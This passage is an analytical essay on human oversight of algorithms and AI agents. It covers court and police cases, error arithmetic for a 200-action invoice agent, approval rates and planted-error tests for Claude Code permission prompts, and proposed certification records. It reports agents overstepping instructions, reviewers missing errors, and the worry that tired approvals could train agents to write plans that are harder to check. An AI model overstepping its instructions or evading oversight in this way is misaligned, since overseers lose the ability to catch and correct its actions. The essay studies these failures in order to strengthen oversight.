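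In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court recognised that the score could be wrong or biased, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning. There is no reason to use the score if it must not change the sentence, but if it may, the defendant depends on the judge noticing when it is wrong.

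Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the system's users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bear more responsibility than the investigators, because they chose to put such a system into use.

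Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, showing that it improves human decisions and that evidence supports the oversight they propose. The public could read the justification, and the agency could not use the tool until it had passed a democratic review. Agencies should not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with oversight.

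People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny County's screeners caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and the people in the bird experiment cut the AI's error rate by more than half. But oversight fails in other places, and this variation strengthens the case for the proposal, because an agency can't assume that its own oversight will work.

A stronger objection is that delay also does harm. While an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval, people keep making decisions without the tool, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually do worse without AI. In Los Angeles, defendants would keep losing cases that the court should have rejected. Agencies could reduce this harm by running a limited trial during the review and submitting the results.

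In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) restate Green's critique and compare careless talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They also infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the analysis measured the loss relative to the AI working alone. If a new model raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90% and its reviewers' accuracy from 69% to 80%, the loss from review would grow from 4 to 10 percentage points, but the decisions would still improve.

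### Other reasons for oversight, and how to test it

Accuracy is one reason to involve a person. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that oversight also ensures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. A person may also recognise that a case is unlike anything in the model's training data.

These are good reasons to require human oversight, but they don't show that the system will make fewer mistakes, so they support a lower risk class less strongly. They also apply only if the person overseeing the system can change the outcome, since an official who can't change it can hardly be held responsible for it.

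Another reply to Green is that oversight can fail because of poor design, which organisations can fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for an effective overseer, which Faas and colleagues summarise:

- *Causal power* is having the means to intervene.
- *Epistemic access* is knowing enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- *Self-control* is being in charge of one's own actions, so not exhausted or drunk, for example.
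- *Fitting intentions* are the motivation to do the job properly.

The conditions help identify why oversight failed. A recruiter who sees only the top 50 of 500 CVs lacks epistemic access to wrong rejections among the other 450. The professionals in the discrimination experiment could reject any recommendation and knew that the generic model used gender, but they may have lacked fitting intentions because their pay rewarded something else. Better explanations would do little to help the recruiter or the professionals.

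Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, a person corrects bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that the two together outperform either alone. A certifier should ask which of these a provider is claiming. Drivers' takeover times, for example, are evidence about handover but not about error detection.

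The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system retrained. Systemic oversight often makes discrimination easier to find. A recruiter who sees a model choose once between a man and a woman can't tell whether it is biased, but an analyst who sees 10,000 such choices probably can.

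Checking everything in real time can also be impractical. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers studied the experts' experience, so it remains unclear whether these strategies catch more errors.

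Testing overseers costs more than filling in a checklist, but the default-judgment study suggests that a large agency could afford it. The 66 students each attended one four-hour session and received a $100 gift card, for a total of $6,600. To establish the right answers, three research assistants each spent about 14 minutes on each of the 188 cases, or more than 130 hours in total. That is a modest expense for a court with 30,000 default-judgment requests a year. A similar test of bail decisions would be much harder, because the right answer can't be found in the case file.

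## AI agents that ask a person for approval

The law students who checked default judgments had seven narrow questions per case and the documents to answer them. Overseeing an AI agent may be much harder. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. One task can involve hundreds of actions, so a rating built around a single decision doesn't fit agents well.

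### Early errors and short summaries

Suppose a company uses an agent to process a month's supplier invoices. The agent reads emails, matches invoices to orders, edits the accounts and schedules payments, taking 200 actions in all. A finance clerk approves its work.

If the agent misreads a supplier's currency at action 12, every later payment to that supplier will be wrong, even though each one agrees with the agent's notes. The clerk might see only a summary that lists all the invoices as matched. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a summary can hide when the decisive action happened.

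*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so individual classifications may be wrong. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail.

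### Four ways to involve the clerk

The company could involve the clerk at different points, and many products combine several of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost in attention | What the clerk can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 100 minutes for 200 actions, at 30 seconds each | Errors that show only across several actions |
| Approve the plan | A few minutes, once | Mistakes in carrying out a sound plan |
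| Review the result | Minutes for a summary, hours for the full record | Errors the summary leaves out |
| Step in on alerts | Little until an alert, then time to work out what happened | Errors that trigger no alert |

People often call all four *human in the loop*, though the term fully fits only approving each action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues against treating human in the loop as a yes/no safeguard, because someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later action. The clerk could approve "match invoices, then schedule payments" without seeing the currency. Reviewing the result would reveal it, but perhaps only after the money had left the account.

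People can also set limits in advance, as some of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did. This takes little attention while the agent works, but people may set the limits badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than either approving each action or having an AI model review them.

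### The arithmetic of 200 actions

If the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, it will make two errors per task on average. A clerk who catches 40% of them will miss 1.2. Assuming errors are independent, each action has a 0.6% chance of being wrong and getting past the clerk, so the chance of at least one missed error is:

1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

| Share of errors caught | Average number missed per task | Chance of missing at least one |
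|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 87% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.1 | about 10% |

An agent that gets 99% of its actions right therefore completes only 13% of these tasks without an error. The clerk raises that to 30%, but would have to catch about 95% of the agent's errors to raise it to 90%.

The clerk may also reject correct actions. At the same 2% rate as the loan officers in the first section, the clerk would wrongly reject about four actions per task, compared with 0.8 errors caught. These mistakes are less serious than wrongly rejecting a loan applicant, because a wrongly rejected payment usually goes out later. But they interrupt the work and give the clerk a reason to stop objecting.

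In practice, errors are not independent. Suppose they come in chains of five, each chain following from one misreading, and the clerk catches either the whole chain or none of it. The clerk still misses 1.2 errors per task on average, but the chance of missing at least one in a task falls to about 21%. Most tasks then go well and a few go very badly. A certifier who sees only the average error rate can't tell this case from one where errors are independent.

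### How often people approve, and how often they should not

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to disagree with.

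Anthropic also commissioned a test with planted errors, which is far more informative. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the finance clerk caught 13.6% of errors, the chance of missing at least one error in 200 actions would be 82%.

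The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the testers would have rejected. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most of these prompts with auto mode, in which an AI model checks the actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

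Even with these caveats, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large. A scheme that gives credit for human approval would rate the prompts as safer than auto mode, even though the prompts stopped far fewer dangerous commands in this test.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who had more reason to look closely. They gave 36 people with basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

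Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), close to the clerk's 40%. But the 39% is the rate for finished pieces of work, not single actions, and it varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

Participants went beyond the required check of the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. In one task, the code ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

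Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. A certifier therefore learns little from asking reviewers whether they are sure. Counting their checks is not much more informative, because many participants ran tests that could not have found the problem.

### How often deployed agents stop

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate its work. An agent that stopped every ten steps would stop about 20 times during the invoice task.

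Frequent stops limit how far an error can spread, but the survey didn't measure how many errors people caught at those stops. The data are from April to November 2025, and the limits may have loosened since. By August 2026, Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue their own goal while checking more output than they can read, so approval becomes routine. Because the agent does the work, the user also loses practice and no longer knows the details of the task. As the agent improves, the user becomes less prepared for the rare case where they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

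Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, developers could end up with agents that write confident, oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check.

Good evidence supports the short-term part of this argument. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

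The claim about long-term decline is plausible but less well supported. The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists is consistent with it, but they were not overseeing agents. Some evidence suggests that people can improve. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 51% of hidden defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done, up from 28%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. These users may have learned where to look, although interruptions don't show how many errors they missed.

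Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are harder to adapt to than earlier tools, such as search engines, because users must authorise actions while a plan is still under way. This is a good reason to expect users to adapt slowly, but not to conclude that they can't adapt. Their remedies include regular breaks, rotating reviewers, practice without AI, and planted errors, with a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

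### Better records of what the agent did

Many agents show a trace, a record of their steps and the reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces, with 12 people in each. In one task, participants used an agent to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was estimating a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only half of the affected participants noticed.

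The researchers then tried several ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A final design based on the list helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

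Other results are more encouraging. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about an agent's errors faster and more accurately with a visual trace than with the coding tool's ordinary logs. But the questions were multiple choice, so participants already knew what to look for, whereas the clerk has to suspect the currency before checking it.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

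Another approach is to have people review only the cases the agent is more likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold using half of the 750 cases and tested it on the other half.

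| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician to meet a 76% reliability target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest clinician success rate at which it still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would need clinicians to review 96 more cases per 1,000. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted when it was wrong.

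However, no clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer. The last row of the table shows that if clinicians got only 75% of the reviewed cases right, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not. The study is good evidence that agents differ in how much review they need, but a hospital would have to measure how accurate its own reviewers are.

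### What to record instead of "human in the loop: yes"

A certifier could replace the yes/no answer with a short record of how the oversight works. The entries below are made-up examples for the invoice agent.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Actions that need approval | All payments above €500 and all changes to bank details |
| Whether they can be undone | Account edits for 30 days; payments only until the bank releases them |
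| Reviewer load | 40 approvals an hour, typically 25 seconds each, from three agents |
| Planted errors caught | 31 of 50 early in a shift, 18 of 50 late |
| Correct actions rejected | 3 of 100 |
| Incidents in six months | Four wrong payments, three of them approved by a reviewer |

The record should describe how people use the agent, because they can often switch approval off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The certifier should also check what the prompts show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) linked 105 of the 290 reports it studied to problems with user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

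**Undoing actions.** Restoring an agent's earlier state doesn't always reverse what it did. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. Restoring the invoice agent's notes wouldn't bring back a payment, and if the plan was wrong, the agent might repeat the mistake. Approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo, so the company could drop many of the other prompts and give the clerk more time for these.

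The example clerk spends about 17 minutes of each hour on approvals, which seems manageable. If the company ran nine agents instead of three, approvals at the same pace would take about 50 minutes. The agents would be unchanged, but the clerk would probably catch fewer errors. The certifier should therefore set a maximum approval load and require a new test if the company exceeds it.

The clerk catches 49% of planted errors overall, but 62% early in a shift and 36% late, so shorter shifts might help more than a new interface. With samples of only 50, the true late-shift rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. The planted errors should include both single bad commands and early misreadings that affect later actions. The certifier should also report how many whole tasks finish with at least one missed error. The EU's draft guidelines similarly judge linked agents by their combined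 output.

Each incident report should record whether anyone approved the action, what the approval prompt showed and how long the person looked at it. If a clerk approved three wrong payments on a screen that never showed the currency, the company should fix the screen before retraining the clerk.
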